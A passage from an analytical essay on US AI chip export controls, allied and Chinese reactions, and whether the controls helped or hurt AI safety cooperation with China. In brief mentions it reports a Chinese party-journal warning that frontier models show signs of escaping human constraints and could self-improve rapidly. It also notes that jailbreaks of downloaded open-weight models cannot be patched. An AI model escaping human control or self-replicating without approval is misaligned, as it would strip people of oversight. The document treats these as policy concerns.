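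Rio's model is built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Graylin and Rosenwasser's only evidence that the shutdown prompted the model is that it appeared two days later. They also mention national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that use Qwen, but those came out in 2025, so the shutdown can't explain them.

Their most striking figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June. OpenRouter's users also tend to be price-conscious, and large companies often buy directly from the company that makes the model, so the figure is weak evidence of what governments and banks use.

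Competitors tried to benefit from the shutdown. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, describes it as an opening for Chinese developers, including Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, reports that Beijing's 360 Security also offered an alternative. Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". None of this shows how many customers left. That would take figures on cancelled contracts, or new government purchasing rules that cite the order.

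If customers did move, AI safety advocates would have a particular reason to regret it. A company that runs a closed model can fix a jailbreak for everybody at once, but Z.ai can't do that for copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

### How much allied goodwill is worth

If Leicht is right, these losses were smaller than they appear. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he criticises safety advocates outside the United States and China for trying to use their own countries' laws and diplomacy to influence American developers. He thinks this mostly fails, because a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask Washington for help. It also lets American opponents dismiss safety rules as "European-style", and makes advocates look disloyal at home, since they are asking their governments to use scarce influence on a global mission. On this view, allies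 had little power over frontier AI, so annoying them did the safety effort little harm.

But Leicht wants advocates in those countries to work on resilience instead, for example by helping governments defend themselves against criminals who use AI. A government that wants to protect its hospitals from a model as good at hacking as Mythos would benefit greatly from using that model first. The G7 countries were asking for roughly this in Evian. Whether allies trust the United States to give them access therefore matters a good deal to his plan, even if it matters less to the plan he rejects.

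### Pressure on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers

Washington has pressed the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking equipment for years, and this pressure follows directly from the chip controls.

The October 2022 controls covered American chipmaking tools, but China could still buy many of the same kinds of machines from ASML or Tokyo Electron. American toolmakers complained that they would lose sales while China bought the machines elsewhere. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to add their own restrictions. Japan's took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September.

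Washington had strong leverage in these talks because it could extend the foreign direct product rule to Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. When BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted countries with adequate controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands. Those governments could write the rules for their own companies, provided the rules were close enough to what Washington wanted.

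The Cairo Review says the 2022 controls dragged both countries "unwillingly" into the contest with China. It adds that they still resist American demands to base controls on what a Chinese factory will make with a machine and to limit what their own citizens may do for such factories. The second demand would affect the engineers who maintain the machines.

Their reluctance is easy to understand, since China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024 and about 40 percent of Tokyo Electron's. Beijing could also retaliate. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Japanese officials had heard threats over the critical minerals that carmakers need. The MATCH Act would add a legal deadline to US pressure.

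The instrument most closely tied to compute governance imposed real costs on two friendly countries, Japan and the Netherlands, mostly to serve a policy they didn't choose. There is less evidence that it harmed cooperation on safety. Japan joined the network of institutes in 2024, after its own equipment rules had taken effect, and the Netherlands takes part through the European Union. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Governments that had lost all faith in Washington would probably not have signed it. But an ally can cooperate on supply chains and China while doubting that it will get access to the next American model.

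### China's official response

Chinese officials have consistently described the chip rules as an attempt to hold their country back. In October 2022 the foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and that December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization.

China responded similarly to the bills of 2026. In July, after news that three chip bills would go into the defense bill, the Chinese embassy's spokesperson, Liu Chang, said Beijing rejected "inserting negative content about China into the draft legislation". Chow also quotes Liu demanding that the United States stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. The statement is about supply chains and free trade. If American officials had meant to express concern about dangerous AI through the controls, the embassy either missed it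 or saw no reason to respond to it.

Beijing has also retaliated. On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS tightened its rules on chipmaking tools and memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. The Cairo Review also counts China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths as retaliation for the controls. The first of those restrictions came in April, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so they are better evidence about the trade war than about the controls.

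More surprisingly, when Washington began to allow sales of H200 chips to China, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying them, although the H200 is better than the domestic chips available. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the aim was to create demand for Chinese chips. They conclude that China is not sprinting toward artificial general intelligence, because a country that wanted the best models above all else would take the better chip.

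Alternatively, a government that expects Washington to change its mind again might accept slower progress now to avoid being dependent later, even if it wants to win. Chinese companies, meanwhile, have gone to some trouble to rent or smuggle the chips their government told them not to buy.

### How Chinese researchers read the safety argument

American advocates claim that people may lose control of advanced AI and that China must not build it first. A Chinese researcher can accept or reject each claim separately.

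Several prominent Chinese scientists have signed joint statements on AI safety with Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers. They include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. A statement agreed at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. The people who attend such meetings are the ones most open to these proposals, so their signatures don't show what Chinese researchers in general think.

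The second claim has lost American advocates at least one colleague. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who worked on Claude at Anthropic, left for Google DeepMind in 2025. In a blog post, Yao attributed about 40 percent of the decision to Anthropic's hostile statements about China, such as calling it an "adversarial nation", but added that most people at the company would probably disagree with that description. This is one person's account, but few people are better placed to judge whether Anthropic's concern for safety is sincere, and Yao evidently did not leave out of doubt that the danger was real.

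Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who now works on AI policy, spoke on a panel with Bengio before the Paris summit. She regretted that US-China relations were getting worse just as the science was advancing, which made it harder for the two countries to manage the risks together.

The United States and China have still kept in contact. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues including Bengio, looks for safety research that the two countries could do jointly without much risk. For each area, it assesses whether the work might advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information, or give one side a chance to harm the other. Joint work on making models more reliable could easily advance dangerous abilities, since a more reliable model is also more useful. The paper finds more promise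 in shared protocols and in verification methods, which would let each country check the other's claims about its AI.

In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

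Officials can learn from an essay in a party journal what they may safely say, even though the essay isn't policy. This one appeared in the same month as Washington's new rule on renting chips. Despite four years of US export controls, the party's theorists evidently did not see warnings about losing control of AI as merely an American trick. The controls may have delayed that conclusion or made no difference to it. By late 2026, people in both countries had plenty of reason to worry about the models themselves.

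### Controls as bargaining power

Defenders' more ambitious reply is that the controls could help bring about an agreement with China. Beijing has little reason to discuss limits on AI with a country that has nothing it wants. China wants chips, or at least its companies do, so an American president could offer some in return for safety commitments.

The controls have given Washington bargaining power. When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. That same month, Washington lifted restrictions on chip-design software after China had agreed to approve exports of rare earths. In November, it suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China suspended its newest controls on rare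 earths. When Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 chip to China in December, he required that the US government receive 25 percent of the revenue.

None of these bargains is known to have included a term on AI safety. American officials used their leverage to get magnets, minerals and money, all of which were in urgent demand at home.

The two countries did make one agreement on AI safety in this period. In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden did not publicly offer chips in return, and BIS tightened the controls sixteen days later. Defenders can fairly say that the controls did not prevent the agreement, but they can't credit the controls with securing it.

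The reply is also in tension with many advocates' reason for supporting the controls. They want to preserve an American lead, and a president who trades chips for promises gives up part of that lead. The licence ban in the December 2026 defense bill would make such a trade harder. Advocates wanted to prevent a president from relaxing the controls for Nvidia, but the ban would also prevent a president from relaxing them in a safety treaty without asking Congress.

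The Chip Security Act might help more directly. If inspectors could verify the location of American chips, they could compare the number in each Chinese data center with the number China had declared. For a treaty, they would also have to know whether thousands of chips were being used to train one enormous model or to answer customers' questions. Huawei's chips would not carry an American tracker, so inspectors could verify less with the American system as China made more of its own chips.

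China would also have to tolerate the trackers, and its first reaction was hostile. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained "backdoors", citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A method that both governments designed might get a better reception than a technically identical one that Congress imposed to catch smugglers.

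Critics think the security case did deeper damage by framing AI risk as a contest with China. An AI system that nobody can control would threaten Chinese and American people alike, which gives both governments a reason to slow down together. But when officials are told that the great danger is China building advanced AI first, evidence of rapid progress becomes a reason to speed up, and anyone who proposes restraint seems to be helping a rival. The Cairo Review points out that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and that he later became a firm supporter of winning it. Defenders answer that the rivalry long predates Washington's awareness of AI safety, and that officials who think in terms of rivals would have ignored an appeal to shared humanity.

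That disagreement depends partly on whether Beijing would have accepted limits it could not easily escape, and the evidence is mixed. China signed the Bletchley Declaration and published the Qiushi essay, but it has spent heavily to become independent of American chips, as a government would if it wanted no foreigner to have a say in its AI. No American president is known to have offered China chips in exchange for safety terms, so its willingness to accept such a deal has not been tested.
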